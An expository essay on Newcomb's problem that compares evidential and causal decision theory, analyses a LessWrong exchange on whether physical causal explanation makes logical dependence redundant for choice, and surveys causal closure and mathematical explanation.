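# Physical causal explanation and other dependence relations as grounds for choice

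## What is the dispute about explanation and dependence in Newcomb's problem?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among the acts open to it. Agents usually choose an act for its effects, as when people carry umbrellas to keep off the rain. But an act can also be correlated with a state of the world that affects the payoff and that the act does not cause. Decisions with this structure are called Newcomb-like problems, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over whether such a correlation is a reason to act.

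Part of the dispute is about what follows if every event in Newcomb's problem, including the choice, has an ordinary physical cause. Some people take this to suggest that a chooser need consider only what the act will physically bring about. Others accept that every event has such a cause but hold that events can also depend on each other in other ways, as when two machines give the same answer because they run the same program. They think this kind of dependence can be just as good a basis for choosing.

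The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is very reliable.

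| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked his readers to imagine a being with such a long record of correct predictions about them and people like them that its next prediction would almost certainly be right. Assuming a success rate of 99%, whichever way the agent chooses, simplifies the arithmetic.

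### Two ways to weigh an act

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by the outcomes to expect on learning that one has performed it. Their view, evidential decision theory (EDT), has a simple formula:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × D(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for a state given that the agent does A, and D(A & Sᵢ) measures how good it is to do A in that state. If the agent cares only about money, and cares about each dollar equally, then:

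V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box has by far the higher expected payoff, and would even with a much less accurate predictor. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, does the same calculation in pounds with 95% accuracy and gets £950,000 for one box against £51,000 for two. Any accuracy above 50.05% is enough, so the predictor only has to do slightly better than a coin toss.

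Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one way of making this exact to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed to drop the conditional probability and use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the idea in 1978, in what Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, calls a now standard formulation. With □→ as shorthand for the "if I were to ... then" conditional, the formula for causal decision theory (CDT) is:

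U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) × D(A & Sᵢ)

The predictor has already acted, so "if I were to take one box, the opaque box would be full" has the same probability, p, as "the opaque box is full". The same is true of "if I were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be full".

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. Lewis later got the same result without using conditionals. His agent lists the hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend causally on its present acts, then averages the value of an act over those hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem only two matter: the million is there whatever the agent does, or it is missing whatever the agent does. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each. (Decision theorists say in such a case that one act "dominates" the other.)

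People who favour taking one box point out that almost everyone who does so gets a million, while almost everyone who takes two gets a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the million was never available to those who got a thousand. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports this reply with an analogy in which a person who presses the button naming her own hair colour gets a million if her hair is blonde and a thousand if it is dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets a million, but a dark-haired person would be foolish to copy them. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the dark-haired person already knows her hair colour. For her, pressing "blonde" would be no evidence of being blonde, so an evidential decision theorist would press "dark" as well. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent doesn't know what is in the box, and the choice is evidence about it.

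Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. *Newcomb's problem*, an encyclopedia article, cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### A twin and a smoker

Other, less far-fetched cases share the structure of Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two isolated prisoners each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. In the twin version, the prisoners think alike and know it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts the probability that they choose alike at 80%. An evidential decision theorist then expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years from silence and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years from confessing, and so stays silent. A causal decision theorist confesses, because doing so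 won't change the partner's choice and saves one year if the partner stays silent and three if the partner confesses. The twins could even be so far apart that no signal could travel between them before both had chosen.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the smoking lesion problem to a public relations effort in the 1950s. When the link between smoking and cancer became widely known, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. Smoking does cause cancer, but the thought experiment asks what would follow if it didn't. (In many tellings the hidden cause is a lesion, not a gene.) Suppose the agent values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and assigns cancer a probability of 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. By the evidential formula, smoking scores −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining scores −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8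 = −2, so the agent should abstain. By the causal formula, smoking is better by 1 unit at any probability of cancer. The evidential answer looks bad here, because abstaining would avoid evidence of the gene without changing whether the agent has it.

So one formula gives the answer many people find sensible with the boxes and an odd answer with the cigarettes, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who wants to take one box and keep smoking has to find a difference between the two correlations.

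### The problem as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which arrows stand for direct causal influence. Newcomb's problem, on the usual understanding, has a graph like this:

choice ← disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box

The disposition is whatever in the agent's makeup, before the prediction, inclines the agent to take one box or two. It influences the choice, and it influences the prediction because the predictor studied the agent, so it is a common cause of both. Neither the choice nor the prediction causes the other.

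To see how the graph works, suppose 10,000 people face the boxes, half disposed to take one box and half disposed to take both. The predictor reads dispositions without error, but one in a hundred people in each group acts against disposition. Then 5,000 people take one box, of whom 4,950 were disposed to and 50 were not. The 4,950 find the million and the 50 find nothing, for an average of $990,000. The other 5,000 take both boxes and average $11,000. These averages are the evidential figures given earlier.

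Now sort the same people by disposition. Among the 5,000 disposed to take one box, every opaque box is full. The 4,950 who followed their disposition got $1,000,000 each, and the 50 who slipped got $1,001,000. Among the rest, every opaque box is empty, and those who took both got $1,000 while the 50 who slipped got nothing. Once the disposition is known, the choice carries no further information about the prediction:

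P(prediction | disposition & choice) = P(prediction | disposition)

In the standard phrase, the disposition "screens off" the choice from the prediction: given the disposition, the two are statistically independent.

Screening off also matters to evidential decision theory (EDT). If an agent knew its own disposition for certain, the evidential formula would rank taking two boxes higher by $1,000, just as causal decision theory does. Ellery Eells defended EDT on similar grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an agent who reflects on its own evidence will end up taking both boxes without any appeal to causation. Defenders of EDT argue similarly that a person who feels the craving for a cigarette already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. The two formulas therefore give different answers only while the agent is unsure about the common cause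 and its choice would give it evidence about that cause.

An intervention on a graph sets a variable from outside, cutting the arrows into that variable and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. This differs from sorting people by what they did. If, after the predictor had filled the boxes, an experimenter tossed a coin for each of the 10,000 people and made them take one box on heads and both on tails, disposition would no longer influence choice. About half of the people in each group would find a million dollars, so taking one box would bring $500,000 on average and taking both would bring $501,000. Someone who follows CDT in effect evaluates each option as if an intervention had produced it.

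Both camps can accept every arrow in this graph. They disagree about whether the agent, while deciding, should cut the arrow from disposition to choice. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong complained that cutting it treats the decision as if it had no causes, when both the decision and the prediction depend on what the agent was like beforehand. A causal decision theorist can answer that the cut is meant to isolate what the act itself contributes, and makes no claim about what causes choices. A scientist who assigns patients to treatments at random does the same without supposing that patients' habits have no causes.

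### An exchange about physical explanation

That complaint came from a LessWrong discussion of whether CDT is good enough once an agent can also rewrite its own decision-making. The opening post criticised timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarises the earlier theory as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. On FDT, one should choose as if setting the output of the function one's decision process computes. The post agreed that taking one box is right but denied that timeless decision theory gives the right reason. It argued that agents who take one box don't control what the predictor did earlier. The box is full because, when the predictor looked, the agent was already the sort who would foreseeably take one box. A superstitious agent who believed that the universe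 punishes greed would also get the million, but that wouldn't make the belief true.

Later in the thread, a participant argued that causes running forward in time can fully explain any case in which a timeless decision theorist meets the predictor, takes one box and wins. The agent's brain or program has a certain structure. The predictor examines it, works out what it will do, and puts the money in the box. Later, the same structure produces the choice, and the agent opens the box, which is already full. This account includes no "logical" cause, so the participant suggested that the notion of logical causation is uncertain, perhaps suspect, and may not be essential for understanding what happens.

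The objection is that if the physical account leaves nothing out, logical dependence seems redundant. One can raise it without accusing anyone of believing in backward causation or calling logical dependence an illusion.

The reply argued that many things have more than one explanation. It accepted that for physical events "a physical (causal) explanation is always possible", but denied that this explanation should be privileged over other knowledge of how events depend on each other. It held that other kinds of dependence can be equally useful, even though there must be some physical account of how they came to hold.

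The reply is controversial only if "useful" means that the agent may rely on the match between choice and prediction when deciding what to do. Nobody disputes that the match is useful to a bystander who watches the agent take only the opaque box and can then bet on what is inside. Any causal decision theorist would tell the bystander to pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the box is full, because the choice is excellent evidence about the contents and evidence is all that matters for a spectator's bet.

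### Three claims in one reply

On that reading, the reply combines three claims. The availability claim is that every physical event has a physical causal explanation. The underpinning claim is that any dependence between physical events was established by some physical process. In Newcomb's problem that process is the predictor's examination of the agent, and with the twins it is whatever made them think alike. The parity claim is that a non-causal dependence can be as good a ground for choice as a causal one. The first two claims are about how the world works and the third is about how to choose, so they need different kinds of support.

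Causal decision theorists commonly accept availability and underpinning but reject parity, and they can do so without contradiction. They agree that the prediction and the choice both have causes, and that the predictor's research explains why the two match. They still take both boxes, because the act has no effect on the money already in place. The smoking lesion case shows why this position is attractive. A gene supplies a complete physical underpinning for the correlation between smoking and cancer, and every tumour has a physical cause, yet quitting still seems pointless. Good and bad grounds for choice both have physical origins, so a physical origin can't be what makes a dependence a good ground.

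The same two claims don't refute parity either. Suppose two copies of one program run on machines too far apart to exchange a signal before both finish, and each must choose whether to cooperate with the other. Engineers copied the program and shipped the machines, so the link between the outputs has a full physical basis, and the voltages in each machine explain its output. But the record of voltages doesn't settle whether a copy weighing its options should suppose that, if it were to cooperate, the other would too. The record covers only what each machine in fact does, while a choice involves comparing at least two options, of which at most one will ever happen. To evaluate the other, the agent needs a rule about what to hold fixed and what to vary. A causal decision theorist holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the distant machine's output, while a functional decision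 theorist varies the program's output wherever the program runs. Both rules are compatible with every physical fact in the case.

The participant who raised the physical objection therefore needs another premise before it bears on what to do, namely that an agent should give weight only to the act's causal effects. That premise may well be true, but it denies parity and needs its own argument. The reply is also incomplete, because it claims that non-causal dependences can be as good as causal ones without giving a test for which ones qualify. Some must be excluded, presumably including the link between the gene and the cigarette.

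## Does every physical event have a physical causal explanation?

Both sides of the LessWrong exchange accepted the availability claim. Philosophers of mind have argued at length about a closely related claim, the causal closure of the physical, which is roughly the idea that physical events never need a cause from outside the physical world. Jaegwon Kim used closure to argue that a non-physical mind would have nothing left to cause. Gibb (2015), in *The Causal Closure Principle*, collected nine published wordings of closure, which are not equivalent.

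Kim proposed several versions of the causal closure principle. On one, tracing the causes of a physical event, and then the causes of those causes, never leads outside the physical domain. A weaker version says only that if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time. David Papineau's version is that all physical effects have sufficient physical causes, meaning causes that guarantee them. A single event rarely guarantees another, so a sufficient cause is usually a collection, such as the striking of a match together with its dryness and the oxygen around it. Quantum mechanics casts doubt on such guarantees, and Papineau has also offered a version for chancy events, on which the physical causes of an effect are enough, by physical law, to fix its chance.

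| Claim | Compatible with an uncaused event? | With an event whose causes fix only its chance? | With non-physical causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing causes never leads outside the physical (Kim) | Yes | Yes | No |
| An event with a cause at a time has a physical cause at that time (Kim) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause (Papineau) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every physical effect has physical causes that fix its chance (Papineau) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
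| Every physical event has a physical causal explanation (availability) | No | Depends on what counts as explaining it | Yes |

An uncaused event satisfies all four versions of closure, because each concerns only events that have causes. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, included the words "which has a cause" in a version of his own to allow for such an event, perhaps the Big Bang. The four versions are therefore weaker than the availability claim, and someone could accept any of them while believing that objects sometimes start to move for no reason. Tim Crane's wording, also in Gibb's list, is stronger because it requires every physical event to have a sufficient physical cause. But the usual arguments for closure concern what sort of causes physical events have, and do little to show that every event has a cause.

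Lowe also noticed that a chain of causes can pass through something non-physical. Suppose brain events are enough to produce a non-physical decision, which makes an arm rise. If causes of causes are causes, the arm's rising has a sufficient physical cause in the brain, and Papineau's principle holds even though the decision is non-physical. Anyone who wants to prove that minds are physical must rule out this possibility. It is less of a problem for the availability claim, because citing the brain events would still explain the movement by physical causes, though the explanation would leave out the decision.

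### Conservation laws and physiology

An old argument for closure starts from the laws of motion. Leibniz held that all changes of velocity come from collisions between material particles. Closure follows from a physics like that, but not from Newton's. As the encyclopedia article *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* explains, Newton also allowed disembodied forces such as gravity to accelerate things, and his system was open-ended, so it could have included a mental or vital force.

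The conservation of energy again seemed to rule out non-physical causes of physical events. Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1847 gave the principle its first fully general mathematical form, opposed the idea of a special life force. Tiehen recounts the reasoning in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*. If a life force could briefly switch off a body's weight, it could raise the body without using energy, switch the weight back on and get work out of the fall, any number of times. Daniel Dennett has similarly argued against non-physical minds on the grounds that changing the path of anything in a brain cell takes energy, which a mind without physical energy could not supply.

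The law of conservation of energy does not by itself show that every physical event has a physical causal explanation. It says that energy stays constant in a closed system, and whether a brain is closed to outside influence is what is in dispute. Lowe points out that dualists, who think minds are not physical, have other replies. They can suppose, as W. D. Hart did, that there is psychic energy which converts into physical energy, or they can deny that minds act by changing energy or momentum at all.

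Tiehen describes a stranger case. Imagine a world physically identical to ours, including its laws, in which a ghostly substance called ectoplasm is about to stop an eight ball on its way to the pocket. A second ghostly substance, "prevectoplasm", blocks the ectoplasm, and the ball drops as normal. The physical world neither gains nor loses energy. Yet the ball would not have dropped without the prevectoplasm, so on many accounts of causation the prevectoplasm is a cause. The case gives no reason to believe in ectoplasm. But if it is coherent, the physical facts and laws don't logically guarantee closure, so the argument for closure has to rest on evidence.

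Papineau thinks the evidence is good. Physiologists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries examined nerves, muscles and cells in increasing detail and kept finding ordinary chemistry and electricity. If special forces were at work in living bodies, someone should have found one. According to Andrew Melnyk, whom Tiehen quotes, scientists find that the best explanations of many physical effects cite only physical causes, and then generalise to all physical effects. They can make the initial finding without assuming that everything is physical.

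The induction is fairly strong, but some kinds of events have been studied much more closely than others. Researchers know in detail how an impulse travels down a nerve fibre, but nobody has followed a human decision cell by cell through a brain. Extending the induction to decisions relies on the brain having the same sorts of cells as the well-studied cases, and on the lack of any anomaly that a new force would explain.

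### Could anyone be justified in believing closure?

Swinburne (2019), in *The Implausibility of the Causal Closure of the Physical*, argues that almost nobody could be justified in believing closure, even if it were true. To be justified in believing a scientific theory, people must have reason to think that it predicts certain events and that those events occurred. Nearly all of this comes from memory and testimony. People trust a memory because they think a past experience left a trace in the brain, which later produced the memory. They trust testimony because they think the speaker's intention to report something caused the words. In both cases a mental event causes a physical one. Closure, as he defines it, rules out such causation, so anyone who argues for closure from scientific evidence relies on something that is false if closure is true.

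Swinburne applies this to the experiments that Benjamin Libet began in the 1980s. Libet's subjects moved a hand when they chose to and reported when they had formed the intention. Electrodes detected a build-up of electrical potential about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, but by Libet's corrected timing the intention came only about 150 milliseconds before the muscle activity. Some neuroscientists concluded that intentions don't cause movements. Swinburne answers that the early brain event may cause the intention, which then causes the movement. He adds that the experimenters could date the intentions only by trusting their subjects' reports.

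Swinburne considers avoiding this problem by stretching the word "memory" to cover any belief caused, through the brain, by a past event, and "testimony" to cover any report with a suitable physical cause. Then evidence about physical events would no longer require experiences to cause anything. He thinks that calculations still would, because to know what a complicated theory predicts, people must trust scientists who consciously saw that the steps were right. His one exception is a scientist who could hold a whole calculation in mind at once, or perhaps finish it within a few minutes.

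Swinburne's argument depends on treating experiences and intentions as non-physical. He defines a physical event as one to which nobody has privileged access, which excludes intentions by definition. Someone who thinks an intention is a brain process that its owner can know about in an extra way could accept everything he says about memory and testimony without giving up closure. His point about calculations also has a weakness, since people trust a pocket calculator without supposing that it consciously sees anything. They need a reliable link between the sum and the display, and they can check for one with sums short enough to hold in mind. So he has a good argument against those who believe that minds are non-physical and have no physical effects, but a much weaker one against closure.

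*Causality, Free Will, and Divine Action* (Herzberg and von Wachter 2019) contains a different objection, by Daniel von Wachter, and a reply by Michael Esfeld. Von Wachter claims that no physical event necessitates a later one. A rolling billiard ball will hit its target unless something stops it, but something always could, and he thinks the same is true of every physical process, however large. He argues that closure would rule out souls or miracles only if no physical event could occur unless earlier ones necessitated it. The weaker claim that physical events in fact have only physical causes can't support the argument, he says, because one would have to rule out souls and God before accepting it.

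Esfeld replied that Kim and Papineau meant the milder claim, and that anyone who takes physics to be true should accept it. He argued that the laws are equations relating the motions of objects to the quantities that determine how those motions evolve, such as gravitational and electromagnetic ones, and that one can't add a clause about outside interference to them. Von Wachter answered that such equations aren't the laws themselves. Kepler's ellipses, for example, follow from the law of gravitation plus the assumption that there are only two bodies. Any equation that predicts how a system will develop holds only if nothing else is acting, and the laws don't guarantee that.

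He is right about the rider. But scientists test it along with the equation whenever they make a prediction, so they can have evidence for it without first settling whether God exists. The availability claim also doesn't require that a cause guarantee its effect. One ball's motion can explain why another moved even if something could have stopped the first ball on the way.

### Why did the atom decay now?

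Nitrogen-13, which hospitals use in some scans, has a half-life of about ten minutes. If an atom of it is intact now, the chance that it decays within t minutes is:

P(decay within t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

That gives the atom about a 6.7% chance of decaying in the first minute and 6.2% in the second. If it survives the first minute, its chance of decaying in the second is 6.7% again, because the chance doesn't depend on the atom's age. If it decays in the first minute, then on standard quantum mechanics, nothing in its earlier state determined that it would decay then rather than in the second.

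Physicists can explain the chance, because the structure of the nucleus and the forces in it determine why the half-life is minutes and not years. Whether they can explain the decay itself depends on what an explanation is. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A particle accelerator made the nucleus, and without that this decay would have had no chance of happening, so on Lewis's view of chancy causation the making of the nucleus is a cause. Citing it helps explain why the decay occurred, but not why it occurred now rather than a minute later, because a later decay would have had the same causes. Lewis accepted this. He thought that chance events have explanations, but that nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another.

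Wesley Salmon, in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), asked for more than a piece of information. To explain an event, on his view, is to show how it fits into a network of physical processes and their interactions. A genuine causal process can carry a mark. If someone holds a red filter in front of a lighthouse lamp, the beam stays red all the way to the cliff. The spot of light sweeping along the cliff is not such a process, because a filter held against the rock colours it at one place and leaves it white further on. (Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities such as energy and charge, an idea he took from Phil Dowe.)

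He also thought that an explanation is complete once it includes every factor that bears on the event's probability, however improbable the event was. The same facts about a nucleus would therefore explain either its decay or its survival, whichever occurred. Some philosophers reject this because the same facts would have been cited for the opposite outcome, so they don't seem to explain either one. These philosophers can say that physics explains the chance of decay but not the outcome.

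The difference between Lewis and Salmon also matters for absences, which are behind Gibb's main objection to closure. A barrier protects a vase from a thrown rock until somebody presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. Gibb uses the powers theory of causation, on which causes are things exercising their powers. On this theory, pressing the button doesn't cause the breakage, but only removes something that would have prevented it. The remaining causes, such as the rock's momentum and the vase's fragility, don't guarantee a breakage or even fix its chance, because they could all have been present with the barrier still standing. Salmon's account gives a similar result, because no process runs from the button to the vase. Lewis would count pressing the button as part of the breakage's causal history, since the vase would have survived otherwise.

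Newcomb's problem also involves an absence, since the natural explanation of an empty opaque box is that the predictor didn't put the million there. An omission transmits nothing, so anyone who wants to count this as a causal explanation has reason to prefer Lewis's looser standard.

The discussion so far has treated chances as basic. Esfeld prefers theories with deterministic equations, in which probabilities reflect ignorance of the exact starting conditions. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic form of quantum theory, gives particles definite positions, which determine when each atom decays. If it is true, there was a physical reason for the timing, though nobody could have known it beforehand. *Varieties of Causal Closure* (Montero, 2003) considers the opposite possibility, that quantum events are purely random and nothing determines even their chances. They would then fall outside causal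 closure.

Even Newtonian physics may allow something of the kind. John Norton's *Causation as Folk Science* (2003) has an example in which a point mass rests on top of a frictionless dome. The shape of the dome makes the mass accelerate, in suitable units, at the square root of its distance r from the top, as measured along the surface:

d²r/dt² = √r

In one solution to the equation, the mass stays where it is forever. But for any time T, there is another solution in which r = 0 up to T and r = (t − T)⁴/144 afterwards. The mass sits still and then begins to slide, though nothing pushed it and nothing else changed. Physics here provides neither a cause for the slide nor a probability for when it starts. Critics reply that no real surface has this exact shape, because real surfaces are made of atoms, and some would exclude such domes from Newtonian mechanics. The example is poor evidence that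 uncaused events happen, but it does suggest that a theory can be thoroughly physical without providing a cause for everything it permits.

### Are there causes in fundamental physics?

Norton used the dome to argue that no principle of causality belongs among the foundations of science. Bertrand Russell had raised a related doubt in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913). He wrote that there are no causes and no effects among bodies that attract one another by gravity, but "merely a formula". A physicist who knows the bodies' positions and velocities at one moment can in theory calculate them for any earlier or later moment. Esfeld quotes the passage and thinks Russell was certainly right about the physics.

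Tiehen describes two arguments from later writers. First, causes normally come before their effects, but the basic dynamical laws work the same way in both directions of time. Second, people pick out small, local events as causes, such as the striking of a match, while the laws connect an event to an entire cross-section of its past. Nothing in the fundamental description distinguishes the match from the rest of that cross-section. In those terms, Oswald's shot is no more a cause of Kennedy's death than a philosophy paper from 1951 or a baseball series thirty years later.

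If there are no causes at that level, it provides no examples of physical events with physical causes, and Melnyk's induction loses part of its sample. Tiehen regards this as a serious problem, though perhaps a solvable one. Defenders of closure can look for examples in thermodynamics and chemistry. They can also restate the principle. *Physical Determinability* restates it as the claim that prior physical events fully determine all physical effects by law, which does not require those events to be causes in the everyday sense.

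Most philosophers who share Russell's doubt keep the notion of cause. Hartry Field, in *Causation in a Physical World* (2003), called fitting it into physics "probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation". He thought people need the notion to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Norton also allows causal talk in limited domains, much as an engineer can treat heat as a fluid for some purposes while knowing it isn't one.

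The usual reply to Russell is that causes belong to a coarser description of the world. "Somebody struck the match" is true of an enormous number of exact arrangements of particles. Given dry wood and oxygen, a flame follows in nearly all of them, and in almost none of the comparable arrangements without a strike. A distant star affects the exact state of the match but almost never whether it lights. The direction of time may also enter at this level if it comes from the highly ordered state in which the universe began, as David Albert argued in *Time and Chance* (2000). Philosophers have not agreed on a full account of how causes emerge, but the causes in decision problems are all of the coarse sort, like a predictor putting money in a box.

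### The version that survives

Taken literally, the availability claim is too strong. Neither the conservation laws nor the physiological record rules out an uncaused event, and if chances are basic, nobody can explain why an atom decayed now and not a minute later. A more modest version has good support. Any physical event that has causes has physical causes, which settle either that it happens or what its chance is. Citing some of these causes explains the event in Lewis's sense. This version is a generalisation from evidence and could turn out to be false. It applies at the coarse level of matches and neurons, and it must count absences as causes where they make a difference. It easily covers ordinary choices and predictions.

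Even so, the modest version covers events only one at a time. In the earlier example, 10,000 people each made a choice, and each choice was predicted, so the modest version implies that there are 20,000 explanations. It doesn't require a person's choice and the prediction about that person to share any cause. If no pair shared a cause, all 20,000 explanations could still be correct, but they wouldn't explain why 99 in every 100 predictions matched the choice.

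## Can an event with a physical cause also have a good non-causal explanation?

Knowing the physical causes of an event doesn't always answer the question someone had about it. Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) gives the example of a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch along each edge, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could start from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and calculate that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. A good one is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's face is too wide for the round hole, since it measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner.

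The good explanation also covers pegs of oak or steel, which the calculation about particles doesn't. But an explanation can leave out the particles and still be causal. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, counts explanations like this one as causal because they still describe in outline how physical forces produce the result. The result here depends on the peg's rigidity, since a peg of soft rubber might squeeze through.

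The bridges of Königsberg are a better candidate. In 1735, when Leonhard Euler considered the problem, seven bridges joined four areas of the town. Five of them touched the central island, and three touched each of the other areas. Nobody had managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Suppose Marta tries, starting on the north bank. She crosses to the island and back by two different bridges, goes on to the eastern district, returns to the island, and crosses to the south bank and back. She is now stuck on the island because she has used all five of its bridges, and she has not crossed the one between the south bank and the eastern district. This is a causal account of her failure, and it could be made more detailed by describing how her muscles moved.

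The other explanation doesn't depend on her route. Anyone who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So for the walk to be possible, every area must have an even number of bridges, except the ones where the walk starts and ends. All four areas have an odd number, and a walk has only two ends, so Marta would have failed whichever way she went.

Lange's simplest case is a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. A causal explanation of her failure might be that she handed them out one at a time and had two left after seven rounds. The mathematical explanation is that 23 isn't divisible by three. Lange agrees that the numbers of strawberries and children were causes of her failure, since with 24 strawberries she would have succeeded. He still calls the mathematical explanation non-causal because it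 works by showing that success was mathematically impossible, whatever the laws of physics, and not by describing what those causes did.

One might object that these explanations depend partly on physical facts. Strawberries don't multiply when people hand them out, and bridges don't vanish when someone crosses a different one. Lange replies that the question takes these facts for granted. If a bridge had collapsed halfway through Marta's walk, her walk wouldn't have counted as an attempt to cross that arrangement of bridges.

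Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, think this reply only moves the causal facts from the answer into the question. Lange's explanation of why honeybees build hexagonal combs is causal, because it involves natural selection for saving wax, but his explanation of why bees that build the most economical combs build hexagons is mathematical. Jha and colleagues conclude that either every application of mathematics to the world becomes a mathematical explanation once someone rewords the question, or the supposed examples were causal all along. Lange (2025), in *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, accepts that the rewording changes what is being explained, but denies that it is underhanded or that his classification is inconsistent. Jha and colleagues' complaint has less force against the bridges,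 because people who wondered about them were already asking about that arrangement.

### Separate explanations and coincidences

Mathematical explanations have a clearer advantage when there are several events to explain at once. Lange's example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the weight of another. Let α and β be the angles of the two cords from the vertical, L and K their lengths, and m and M the upper and lower weights. With g for the strength of gravity, the potential energy is:

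U(α, β) = −mgL cos α − Mg(L cos α + K cos β)

The pendulum can stay at rest where a tiny change in either angle leaves the energy unchanged, which requires sin α = 0 and sin β = 0. Each part can therefore hang straight down or balance straight up, giving four positions.

A second double pendulum, with unevenly distributed weight and springs attached, also has at least four such positions. Its energy has a different formula, so it needs a separate calculation. Each calculation explains one pendulum, but Lange argues that putting the two calculations side by side wrongly makes the similarity look like a coincidence.

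A mathematical argument covers both. Each pair of angles corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the energy for that pair gives the point's height. Except in certain degenerate cases, the number of low points minus saddle points plus high points on a torus is zero. There must be at least one low point and one high point, so there must also be at least two saddle points, which makes at least four positions in all.

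Explaining a pattern doesn't always take mathematics, though. In a case that Lange borrows from Philip Kitcher, more boys than girls were born in London for 82 years in a row. Listing the causes of every birth would make this look like an enormous coincidence, but R. A. Fisher's evolutionary explanation shows that it wasn't one. Fisher's explanation is causal. The usual explanation of why choices match predictions in Newcomb's problem is also causal and cites the agent's disposition.

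### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave a general reason to doubt that anything else contributes to an event that has a complete physical cause. Suppose a headache is something over and above the activity in a person's brain, and it makes the person reach for an aspirin. If physics is causally closed, the brain activity was already enough to move the hand. The movement could have had two separate sufficient causes, as when two assassins' bullets strike at the same moment, but it is hard to believe that this happens every time anyone acts. So the headache plays no part in causing the movement unless it is itself a physical event.

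The argument about headaches doesn't directly threaten the strawberry explanation, since nobody thinks the indivisibility of 23 caused the mother's hands to move. In *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), Kim also proposed that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. This principle permits both the causal and the arithmetical explanation, because they are not independent of each other. A full account of what the mother's hands did would include how many strawberries she handled and how many children she served, and the arithmetic applies to those same numbers. The two explanations may also answer different questions, such as why the spare strawberries ended up in the bowl and why there had to be spares. Andersen, in *Complements, Not Competitors*, argues that causal and mathematical explanations complement each other once one specifies finely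 enough what each is explaining.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered the exclusion argument with program explanation. When boiling water cracks a glass flask, a particular molecule starts the crack by hitting the glass. The temperature doesn't also hit the glass, but it ensures that some molecule will hit it hard enough, much as a computer program ensures that a result will appear on the screen although the circuits do the physical work. On this view, only the lower-level properties act, but an explanation that cites the temperature can be just as good. It also includes a fact that an account of the one molecule leaves out, which is that another molecule would probably have cracked the flask if that one hadn't.

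Christian List and Peter Menzies went further in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). For them, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, which takes two conditionals:

C □→ E (if C were to occur, E would occur)

¬C □→ ¬E (if C were not to occur, E would not occur)

The headache passes both tests, because the person reaches for the aspirin only when the headache is present. The exact pattern of firing in the person's brain may well fail the second test. Without that pattern, there would probably have been a slightly different one that was also a headache, and the person would still have reached for the aspirin. In that case the headache makes the difference rather than its exact physical basis, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion. If the movement did depend on the exact pattern, the result would change, so on their account the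 question is partly empirical.

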